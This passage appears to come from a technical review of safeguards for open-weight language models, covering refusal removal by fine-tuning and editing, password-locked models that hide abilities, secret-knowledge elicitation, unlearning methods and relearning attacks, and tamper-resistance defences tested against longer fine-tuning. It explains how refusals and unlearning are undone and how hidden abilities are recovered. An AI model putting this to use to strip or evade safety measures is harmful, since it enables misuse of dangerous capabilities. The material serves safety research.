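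The gap generally grows with size, but it dips at 70 billion weights because that model already complied fairly often before fine-tuning. In the Qwen family it rises from 0.03 at 1.5 billion weights to about 0.6 at 32 billion and 72 billion, though much of that rise comes from the larger original models refusing more. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion weights, is an exception. It complied with 74% of dangerous requests as released, and fine-tuning lowered both its compliance and its accuracy.

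The formula gives credit for guessing. If we correct for this with the formula for *k* given earlier, the capability of the stripped Llama models grows about 2.6-fold from the smallest to the largest, instead of 2.1-fold, so the published measure if anything understates the trend. A more serious problem is that the researchers measured accuracy on harmless questions, while on dangerous ones they scored whether the model complied and didn't check its answers against expert ones. As Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, a model that is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones would look more capable than it is.

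### Whether removal damages the model

Stripping out a model's refusals seems to do too little damage to make it much less useful for anything dangerous. Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics. For the largest model in each of five families, no score moved by more than 1.5 percentage points, and some went up. The 70-billion-weight Llama-3 scored 79.9% on general knowledge before the edit and 79.8% after.

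All five models did lose points on a fourth test, TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The drops ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues did not find this surprising, because many of the questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics chat models refuse to discuss.

Fine-tuning worsens a model's answers more than editing out a direction does. Dombrowski and colleagues had another AI model grade answers to harmless trivia questions. The 8-billion-weight Llama's score fell from 93% to 70% after fine-tuning on harmful examples, but only to 92% after the edit. Its WMDP-Bio score was 73% or 74% in all three cases, which suggests that fine-tuning made its answers worse without removing the knowledge.

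The damage from fine-tuning also shrinks as models grow. The 405-billion-weight model lost only 5 points on the trivia questions, so the objection is weakest for the largest models, which matter most. It still has some force, because all these tests use short questions. Arditi and colleagues regard all their measures of coherence as flawed, and a model could do well on them and still become incoherent during a project lasting days.

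### How easily refusals disappear

In 2023, Gopal and colleagues reported that removing refusals from Llama-2-70B cost about $200. A year later, Arditi and colleagues put the cost of their edit at under $5 for a model of the same size. Joad and colleagues say that others turned Arditi's finding into a method of attack within the year. These low costs help explain the roughly 7,000 public models without safeguards that Casper cited.

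Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. After Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama on 1,000 safe replies, many of them refusals, its compliance with dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 86%. Qi and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise conversations, which raised its share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training barely affected a model from Google's Gemma family, so refusals are sturdier in some models than in others. Still, a hospital or law firm that adapts an open-weight model for ordinary work may remove its safeguards without knowing.

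Developers have often tested only the version that refuses. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had measured what their models could do once someone had removed the refusals. Testing only the refusing version can be badly misleading, because larger models may refuse as reliably as small ones while containing much more knowledge. In the figures above, the Llama models with 1 billion and 405 billion weights both look almost harmless as released.

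### Hiding an ability on purpose

When a model refuses, users can tell that it might be able to answer. A developer could instead train the model to act ignorant. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models to see whether safety testers could uncover a hidden ability, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model to answer well if the request contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model.

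The ability is certainly in this model's weights, because anyone with the password can see it. Many fine-tuning experiments can't show this, since a model that answers well after fine-tuning has removed its refusals could have learned something from the fine-tuning itself.

Fine-tuning on a few good worked answers usually restored most of the ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one example was often enough. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a full solution.

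Examples from one locked subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. A holder who lacks expert material on the dangerous subject might therefore succeed with examples from another hidden subject. Examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked were not very effective, however, so a developer who hid only one narrow subject would leave a holder with fewer useful examples.

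Greenblatt and colleagues also found conditions under which recovery was harder:

- When the worked answers came from a weaker model, the locked model overtook its teacher but often stayed well below its full ability.
- When the researchers had no good answers and could only mark the model's own attempts right or wrong, they recovered most of the programming ability. They did much worse in mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated was so bad that there was little correct work to reward.
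- When they locked tiny models from the start of training instead of afterwards, unlocking took two to four times as much data, though the total was still small.

The second condition is the most relevant to dangerous knowledge, because a novice who cannot tell a right answer in virology from a wrong one can neither write good examples nor mark the model's attempts. But Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to protect their locks against fine-tuning, so their results are weak evidence of what a determined developer could achieve.

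*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied models that use a fact but deny knowing it. One gave advice suited to a particular gender but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another followed instructions written in code but would not reveal them. A third gave hints about a secret word without saying it. A smaller AI model, acting as auditor, then used various techniques to try to guess each secret.

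The most effective techniques had the model continue a text in which the secret was about to be revealed, without looking inside the model. Qi and colleagues' models similarly continued a harmful reply that had already begun. The auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time with the gender and the coded instructions, though for gender, guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The secret word was much harder to extract, and nearly every technique failed. Results improved when the researchers had the model give the word in another language, so the training seems to have suppressed one English word more than the idea behind it.

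Nobody fine-tuned these models to make them answer, so someone who holds the weights has stronger means than the auditor had. The experiment is more useful as a warning about inspection. Reading the activations helped the auditor, but less than one might expect, because a model can refuse a question without retrieving the answer. Finding no trace of a subject in a refusing model's activations therefore does not show that it is missing from the weights.

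## Whether unlearning deletes knowledge or hides it

Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge. Unlearning is a more ambitious attempt to make a model behave as if it had never read certain material, without the expense of training a new one. Privacy law, which gives people a right to have their data erased, prompted much of the early work. Researchers later applied the same methods to hazardous subjects.

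*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts unlearning methods by whether their inventors intend to remove knowledge or suppress it. But it also notes growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge work more like suppression.

### What unlearning trains a model to do

Nearly every method starts with two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and the retain set covers what it should keep.

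The simplest approach runs ordinary training backwards. Ordinary training reduces the model's loss, which for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. A probability of 90% means a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 1% means a loss of 4.6. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set until the correct words become very unlikely. Used alone it tends to wreck the model, because −ln *p* has no upper limit and there is always more loss to gain. Developers therefore usually add a term for the retain set, which gives a method called gradient difference:

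*L* = −*L*(forget) + *α* *L*(retain)

Training minimizes *L*, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The number *α* sets how much the retain set counts. In one variant, the retain term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* from the previous section, measured between the new model and the original. This discourages the model from changing its answers on the retain set.

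Negative preference optimization (NPO) deals with the missing limit. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives to an answer in the forget set, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The formula that Ren and colleagues print then simplifies to

*L* = (2/*β*) ln(1 + *r*^*β*)

where *β* is a positive number the developer chooses. With *β* = 1, the loss starts at 1.39 and has fallen to 0.02 by the time the answer is 100 times less likely than before. Hardly anything is left to gain, and the push to lower the answer's log-probability has shrunk to about 2% of its starting strength. Gradient ascent would still be pushing as hard as at the beginning.

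A second family works on activations instead of answers. Its best-known member is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which the creators of the WMDP test published alongside it:

*L* = ‖*h*(forget) − *u*‖² + *α* ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

Here *h* stands for the activations at a chosen layer, *h*₀ for the original model's activations on the same text, and *u* for a fixed target in a random direction. The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. After this training, text about pathogens produces activations close to noise at that layer, so the later layers receive little usable information. Other text produces roughly the same activations as before.

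Circuit breaking is similar but has no fixed target. It only requires the activations on the forget set to point somewhere new:

*L* = cos(*h*(forget), *h*₀(forget)) + *α* ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖

The cosine is 1 when the new activations point the same way as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles.

Developers can also train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. The loss is −ln *p*("I don't know"), usually with a retain term added. This is refusal training with a different target sentence. Ren and colleagues class both this method and RMU as suppression, and gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal.

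These formulas measure only the model's answers or activations on the forget set, not what knowledge could still be recovered from the weights. Setting the gate to 0 in the toy model from earlier could satisfy them. Only experiments can show whether a particular method does more than that.

### The held-out-facts test

The obvious experiment is to measure relearn time, described earlier. The result can be hard to interpret because the model may have learned the facts again from the fine-tuning data. Relearn time is also misleading for methods built to slow fine-tuning.

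Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around this. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, which was 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the original model would have learned 1949 instead. The fact is gone only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

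*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the true answer, *θ* the original weights and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, nobody could work out the answer from the weights, however clever the method.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

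1. The developer unlearns a set of facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some gives no help in guessing the rest.
2. The researchers split the facts at random into two groups, *T* and *V*.
3. An attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on the facts in *T*.
4. The researchers test the model on the facts in *V*, which the attacker never used.

To see why this works, suppose a model knows the opening years of 100 railway stations, and two developers each use their own method to make it forget them. An attacker then trains each version on the opening years of 80 stations. The other 20 become multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing gets about 5 right.

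| Model | Correct out of 20, before the attack | Correct out of 20, after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 18 |
| Never taught about stations | 5 | 5 |
| Unlearned, method A | 5 | 16 |
| Unlearned, method B | 5 | 5 |

Before the attack, methods A and B look equally good. Afterwards, the model treated with A gives the right year for most of the 20 stations. It cannot have learned those years from the other 80, because the model that was never taught about stations got the same training and still does no better than chance. The years must have still been in the weights, and training on the 80 undid whatever was hiding the whole group.

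Deeb and Roger summarise the result as a recovery rate, the unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. The rate is 16/18, or 89%, for Method A and 5/18, or 28%, for Method B, although the attack recovered no knowledge from Method B's model. Even perfect deletion gives a rate well above zero, because a model guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time.

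### What the test found

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. They used three sets of facts the model had learned in pre-training: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For each set, the attacker had 628 facts and the researchers held back 157. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers, each adjusted to reduce the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

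The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on each of these sets. Correcting for guesses lowers this a little. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 70%. By the formula for *k* given earlier, the two models then know 73% and 61% of the answers. The corrected rate is about 83%, so most of the knowledge was still there.

To test whether the methods were too gentle because they had to preserve everything else, Deeb and Roger made RMU much more aggressive. Fine-tuning still brought back most of the unlearned years, even when RMU had reduced accuracy on the retain set to 25%, so the unlearning had damaged the knowledge it was supposed to preserve more than the knowledge it targeted.

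Deeb and Roger got a different result with facts the model had learned recently. They invented people with random birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and applied the same unlearning methods. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on false answers had rates below 35%. As a control, they gave the attacker's training to a model that had never seen the birth years, and it scored 31.2% at best. So those two methods may have come close to deleting the birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make its effects easier to reverse. Many unlearning studies use invented facts like these, and their results probably overstate how well the methods would work on virology learned in pre-training.

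The test could miss hidden knowledge if a model hid each fact separately. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case. They taught a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them and keep answering about the others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but the attack soon brought it back to 83%. This is reassuring because the researchers knew the birthdays were in the weights, and the test detected them. They still warn that passing the test does not prove removal, since facts hidden in different parts of the model might not come back together. The test also cannot be used for skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent facts.

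For someone who wants to recover dangerous knowledge, the implication is that a partial collection of facts may be enough to unlock the rest.

### Recovery without any of the forgotten material

Other experiments suggest that even a partial collection may be unnecessary. The cleanest, *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025), used small image classifiers instead of language models because it was practical to retrain one from scratch without the forget set for comparison.

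Researchers tried to make an image classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a classifier recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it has seen that picture. A classifier retrained without the 500 pictures recognised slightly under half of them, and more training on the remaining pictures did not change this. Several unlearning methods, including circuit breaking, brought the original classifier down to about the same level. But after more training on the remaining pictures alone, the classifiers treated with these methods recognised nearly all of the 500 again.

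Something similar happens in language models. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, applied RMU to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and its score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell from 58.3% to 47.9%. They then fine-tuned it only on text from the retain set, and the score rose to 55.2%, recovering 70% of the loss. The same fine-tuning left the original model at 58.1%, so the models were not learning cybersecurity from the text.

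Researchers disagree about which texts restore unlearned knowledge when a model is fine-tuned on them. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Hu and colleagues recovered forgotten passages with text on related topics, while Łucki and colleagues and Deeb and Roger succeeded with text that reveals very little about the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* proposes that the form of the sentences matters more than their topic. In its main example, fine-tuning on sentences about other people in the same format restored the forgotten answers, but fine-tuning on text about the same people in a different format did not.

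If this is right, a developer cannot rely on the scarcity of good material about a dangerous subject to protect an unlearned model. That scarcity gives O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models some protection, because they would have to learn the subject from such material. An unlearned model may need only a little further training to recover what it knew, and a company that fine-tunes one for ordinary work could cause this by accident.

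### Rounding and inner traces

People who run large models on modest hardware often round the weights to save memory, which can accidentally undo unlearning. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.48 to 0.51, both values round to 0.5 at one decimal place, so rounding erases the change.

Siddiqui and colleagues discuss earlier work in which rounding a language model's weights was enough to restore forgotten knowledge. They suspect this happens because unlearning spreads its changes over billions of weights, so each weight hardly moves. In their own image classifiers, fine-tuning restored forgotten knowledge but rounding did not. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) also reports cases in which a language model's knowledge stayed hidden after its weights were rounded to 4 bits but returned with further training. A method that survives rounding may therefore still leave knowledge that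 further training can recover.

Researchers can also look for traces of the knowledge in a model's layers, often with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read an answer from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the model still has the knowledge, but a failure proves little, just as a model's refusal to answer doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do badly on models treated with RMU, even though people have extracted the knowledge from the same models with carefully worded requests. RMU scrambles the activations when the subject comes up, so a probe has little to read.

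A model may also recognise an answer that it no longer produces. Dombrowski and colleagues used a method that can detect this, scoring multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gives each option.

### Twenty methods compared in 2026

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included this kind of recognition test in a broad comparison, *K-Bench*. They invented 5,000 people and fine-tuned three open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, on the people's birth dates, addresses, occupations and employers. Then they used 20 published methods to try to make the models forget 1,000 of the people. The models worked as agents, using tools over several steps, and the researchers searched everything the models wrote for the secrets.

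Reading only the final answers would have missed most of the leaks. Before any unlearning, the Llama model revealed the secret in 15% of its final answers. The figure rose to 68% when the researchers also counted a summary they asked for afterwards.

Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the 20 methods demonstrably removed the secrets. In 32 of the 60 combinations of method and model, the agent failed to finish at least half of its tasks properly on one of the two sets of questions. An agent that fails this often leaks little, but it may still know the secrets. The Llama model was already failing about half the time before unlearning, so its failures are weaker evidence that unlearning damaged the agent.

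A closer study of five standard methods measured recognition with four-option questions. The number in brackets is a general usefulness score from 0 to 1.

| Method | Llama, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion | Qwen, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100% (0.90) | 100% (0.91) | 100% (0.90) |
| Gradient ascent | 59% (0.00) | 25% (0.00) | 90% (0.51) |
| Gradient difference | 61% (0.13) | 29% (0.50) | 32% (0.01) |
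| NPO | 95% (0.90) | 40% (0.85) | 95% (0.89) |
| NPO with a divergence term | 98% (0.91) | 94% (0.88) | 100% (0.88) |
| "I don't know" | 95% (0.90) | 58% (0.75) | 86% (0.91) |
| Never taught the secrets | 11% (0.90) | 14% (0.92) | 13% (0.90) |

On Llama and Qwen, every method that left the model about as useful as before also left it able to recognise at least 86% of the secrets. After NPO, the Llama model gave about a third less of the secret information in answer to open-ended questions (its recall score fell from 0.78 to 0.52), but it could still pick nearly all of it out of a list.

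Mistral is the exception. NPO cut its recognition of the secrets to 40% with little loss of usefulness, the nearest any of the five came to deletion. But the treated model failed 55% of its tasks as an agent, and a model that had never learned the secrets recognised only 14% of them. The best method also varied from model to model across the full comparison, so a developer cannot rely on results from another model.

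The experiment probably makes the methods look more effective than they are, for two reasons. Yu and colleagues only read what the agents wrote, whereas anyone who downloads a model can also alter its weights. They had also added the secrets by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to delete than facts learned in pre-training. The most successful defence overall, which was not one of the 20, garbles the names in a request before the model processes them and leaves the secrets in the weights. A company could use it on its own servers, but someone running a downloaded copy would leave it out.

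### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Perhaps these methods fail because the models they produce don't behave enough like models that never learned the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when the match is nearly perfect. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the divergence between the two was close to zero.

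The bilingual model's answers now showed no more knowledge of Korean than the other model's. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. They got the same result when the skills to be forgotten were multiplication and division. The experiment supports the argument of earlier researchers, including Patil, Hase and Bansal, that information left in the weights makes forgotten knowledge quick to relearn. It also suggests that a better formula for the answers will not be enough by itself, since these answers were already almost ideal.

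Lee and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a network that started from random weights, training it to copy the same English-only outputs. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Training one model to copy another's outputs is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. It helps here because the new network learns only from the old one's outputs. In the toy model, a copy made while the gate is at 0 is trained only on zeros, so it learns none of the knowledge behind the gate.

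In practice a developer has no perfectly ignorant model to copy, and would have to copy an unlearned one. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. All the copies relearned the forgotten material more slowly than the models they came from, and some relearned it almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, which would put *R*, the measure introduced earlier, near 1. However, a copy's resistance to relearning depended on how well the original had been unlearned. In arithmetic, RMU left its model with 62% accuracy on the skills to be kept and 6.8% on those to be forgotten, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the uncertainty method. The copy of the RMU model also resisted relearning less.

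The drawback is that training a fresh network costs about as much as pre-training. To save some of this, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again, and then repairing it by distillation:

new weight = (1 − *α*) × old weight + *α* × *β* × noise

If *α* is 0, nothing changes, and if *α* and *β* are both 1, the network is random. With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.35. Greater damage made the repaired model relearn the forgotten material more slowly, but the repair also took more training. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and needed 60% to 80% as much computing as that retraining.

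That saving leaves out the cost of training the original model. With it included, the method costs 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as training once on filtered data. Its main advantage is that it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training text, whereas perfect filtering requires checking every document. A company that already planned to distil its model would also get much of the benefit at little extra cost.

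Results on a realistic model were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Google's Gemma 2, with about 2 billion weights, and attacked it in seven ways. The treated model regained its WMDP knowledge more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning. But its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. This explanation is plausible but untested. Kimi K3 has more than a thousand times as many weights as this Gemma model, and nobody has shown that the method works near that size.

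### Moving the weights further from the original

Distillation into a fresh network produces weights that have little in common with the old ones. Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether this distance itself makes unlearning harder to reverse. They measured it as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. In their image classifiers, the methods that were easiest to reverse, including circuit breaking, had moved the weights least.

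They also tried blending the original and unlearned classifiers, such as by taking 70% of each weight from one and 30% from the other. For the easily reversed methods, every blend worked well, while blends of the original and the retrained classifier worked badly. Distance was a better predictor of reversibility than how well the blends worked.

This led to two simple methods. One adds random noise to all the weights and then trains the classifier on the retain set to repair it. The other makes distance part of the objective:

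*L* = *L*(retain) − *λ* × distance from the original weights

Here *λ* sets how strongly training pushes the weights away. Both methods resisted relearning much better than earlier ones, but the most resistant methods were also the least accurate on new pictures.

Chen and colleagues argue that distance is the wrong thing to aim for in language models. Random damage moves the weights a long way too, and a ruined model will look as if it has forgotten. In their view, it matters more which weights move. They score each weight by how much the model relies on it for the forget set compared with the retain set:

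importance = |weight| × (activity on the forget set ÷ activity on the retain set)

Activity means how strongly the weight's input responds to the text. Fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to that input, so a weight whose input is silent on ordinary text will not move when someone trains on ordinary text. A change made there should last. Among working models, a measure based on this idea predicted resistance to relearning considerably better than distance did, with a rank correlation of −0.78 against −0.36. (A value of −1 would mean that it ranked the models perfectly.)

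They then used the same principle to build a method that sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. They first tested it on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, which they had taught details about invented authors. After fine-tuning on a mixture of forgotten and retained text, a score for how much of the forgotten text the model would reproduce rose to 0.74 for RMU, but only to 0.10 for the new method. A model that had never seen the forgotten authors reached 0.07. This is close to deletion, but the strongest version of the method cut the model's general usefulness from about 0.60 to 0.38. As with K-Bench, the facts came from fine-tuning and were probably easier to delete than most.

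On the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, where the knowledge came from pre-training, the method lowered the cybersecurity score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on retained text did not raise it again. But after correction for guessing, the model retained more than half of its earlier cybersecurity knowledge. Its MMLU score also fell from 78.8% to 66.8%, a large loss for a model that someone wants to use. Chen and colleagues report no test of fine-tuning this model on cybersecurity text, which a determined attacker would try next. They acknowledge that their explanation weakens in that case, because such text makes the silent inputs active again.

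## Training a model to resist later modification

Unlearning objectives cover only the model as the developer finishes it, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them later. Tamper-resistance training includes that later fine-tuning in the training objective. The developer searches for weights such that harmful fine-tuning either makes no progress or ruins the model. When Tamirisa and colleagues published one of the best-known methods in 2024, they noted that some people thought the problem intractable.

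Someone who tampers with a model wants it to comply with harmful requests and to remain capable enough to be useful. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) sorts fifteen defences by which of these two outcomes they try to prevent. Twelve use anchoring, which aims to stop harmful fine-tuning from working. The other three use self-destruction, which lets the fine-tuning work but makes the model lose its general ability in the process. In the toy model from earlier, anchoring makes the gate hard to move, while self-destruction ties the gate to the knowledge.

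Many of these defences protect only a model's refusals. Some, including Tamirisa and colleagues' method, can also protect unlearning.

### Four training formulas

Despite their variety, the fifteen defences use only four templates for the training formula, according to Zloczower and colleagues. All four contain the same basic term:

*A*(*θ*) = *S*(*θ*) + *C*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights. *S* is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and *C* is low when it does ordinary tasks well. Training without *C* would produce a useless model.

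One template trains the model to withstand small disturbances:

*L* = max *A*(*θ* + *δ*) + *λ* *C*(*θ*)

The maximum is taken over every disturbance *δ* up to a chosen size, and *λ* sets how much the second term counts. The goal of training is therefore to find weights that keep the model safe and useful even under the worst permitted disturbance. Vaccine, a defence from 2024, disturbs the activations, which are the model's internal numbers. The developer trains the model to refuse despite these disturbances, in the hope that it will also refuse after fine-tuning has shifted the activations.

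Suppose a model refuses as long as one weight stays above 0. Ordinary refusal training leaves that weight at 0.1. Training the model to keep refusing when the weight is disturbed by up to 1 raises it to 1.1. If each step of harmful fine-tuning lowers the weight by 0.01, the refusals last 110 steps instead of 10. But the limit of 1 applies only during the developer's training. Someone who downloads the model can run 120 steps, which lowers the weight by 1.2 and ends the refusals.

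Another template tries to strip useful information from the activations:

*L* = *A*(*θ*) − *β* *H*(*θ*) + *α* *P*(*θ*)

*H* is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign rewards the model for assigning them low probability. *P* penalises any useful structure in the activations when the model processes harmful text. RepNoise, the main example, pushes those activations towards random noise, much as RMU does in unlearning, so fine-tuning has little structure to build on. The weakness is that the formula covers only the activations the model had when the developer finished. Further training changes the weights in the earlier layers, so the later layers receive different activations.

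A developer can also simulate the attack:

*L* = *A*(*θ*) + *λ* *Q*(*θ*′), where *θ*′ = the weights after a simulated attack

*Q* is a penalty that depends on how the attacked model behaves. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, works roughly like this:

1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning.
2. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would.
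3. The developer measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
4. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage, and repeats the process with other attacks.

The adjustment in step 4 is hard to calculate exactly because a small change to the original weights alters every later step of the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate it by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, which lets them assume that any change that would improve the attacked copy would also improve the original.

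The choice of *Q* turned out to matter a great deal. An obvious choice rewards a high loss for the attacker. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss shoot up in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge they therefore rewarded entropy instead, which measures how undecided the model is about the next word:

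entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The entropy for four words is 1.39, the maximum, if each has a probability of 25%, and 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each. With this reward, training eventually stopped the simulated attacker at every step, and Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the safeguards held against real attacks of hundreds of steps. However, the developer still has to choose which attacks to simulate and how long they last.

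The remaining template links harmful learning to damage elsewhere:

*L* = *A*(*θ*) + *K*(*θ*)

In SEAM, a self-destruction defence, *K* is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. A gradient is a list of how fast a loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If *g* is the gradient for harmful examples and *b* the gradient for ordinary ones, a small harmful training step of size *η* changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about

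−*η* (*g* · *b*)

When an attacker takes a small fine-tuning step of size *η*, the loss on ordinary tasks changes by about −*η* times the dot product of the attack's gradient and the ordinary-task gradient. If the gradients are at right angles, the change is about zero and the attack leaves ordinary performance intact. SEAM trains them to point in opposite directions. If each has length 2 and *η* is 0.1, the dot product is −4 and the loss on ordinary tasks rises by about 0.4. The approximation is good only close to the released weights. Both gradients change as the weights move, and nothing keeps them opposed after the model is released.

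In each template, then, the developer trains against a limited picture of the attacker, and a holder can go beyond it.

### Early tests and longer attacks

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested RepNoise and TAR and was the first serious challenge to their published results. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changes that had little to do with the defences were enough to overturn the original conclusions. Some tests changed only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples. Others changed the implementation of the training program or the fine-tuning data.

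Zloczower and colleagues asked whether a defence that works against an attack still works when the attack runs for longer. They cite advice from an older field, the study of inputs designed to fool image classifiers. Researchers in that field recommend checking whether doubling an attack's steps makes it succeed more often, since few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Researchers applied each of six defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the set three times, for a total of 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, for a total of 72 runs. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run. The harmfulness score ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects how useful the answers are for harmful requests.

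In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, with an average increase of 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference: the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. The attack also did not have to damage the model. When Llama-2 protected by Vaccine was attacked, its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while its general ability improved.

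The count of 72 makes the defences look slightly worse than they are, because it includes increases as small as 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on a model called Zephyr. VAA is a relative of Vaccine that gives extra weight to the examples on which the model's safety training is currently weakest. But it lowered Zephyr's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425, and the strongest attack lowered it further to 0.378. On another model, Qwen3, VAA failed to keep harmfulness low, but the attack cut general ability from 0.455 to 0.255, close to the score for random guessing, which left the model of little use to its holder.

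Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning. The delay was often short. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, over the same part of training as in the undefended model. An attack of 3,375 steps is also not large, since Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

The researchers ran each combination in the experiment only once. Of the four defences used as examples above, they tested only Vaccine, and they tested no defence that works by stripping information from the activations. They measured willingness to help with harmful requests, not dangerous knowledge.

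### Many attacks on many models

A defence that holds against longer fine-tuning might still fail against a different kind of tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested for this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Two of the attacks were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, to represent accidental tampering. For each model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge exam.

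That condition is important because a badly damaged model can look dangerous. Without it, one version of Qwen3 became very compliant, but its exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

Every one of the 21 models was vulnerable to at least one attack, with a worst result above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale of harmfulness. Five of them were versions of Llama-3 with published defences, including circuit breaking and TAR. TAR did best, lowering the worst result by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of this loss to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

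They also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the settings their inventors recommended. Four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's on two of the three models. Two other defences made the Llama models far less capable, and the attacks still brought average harmfulness to 0.70 or more.

The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. One defence, Booster, simulates a single harmful training step. Once Hossain and colleagues had adjusted its settings, it reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82. So such a defence could benefit a hospital that fine-tunes a model on data with a few bad examples, even though a determined attacker would defeat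 it.

There is no sign that larger models resist better. In preliminary tests, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

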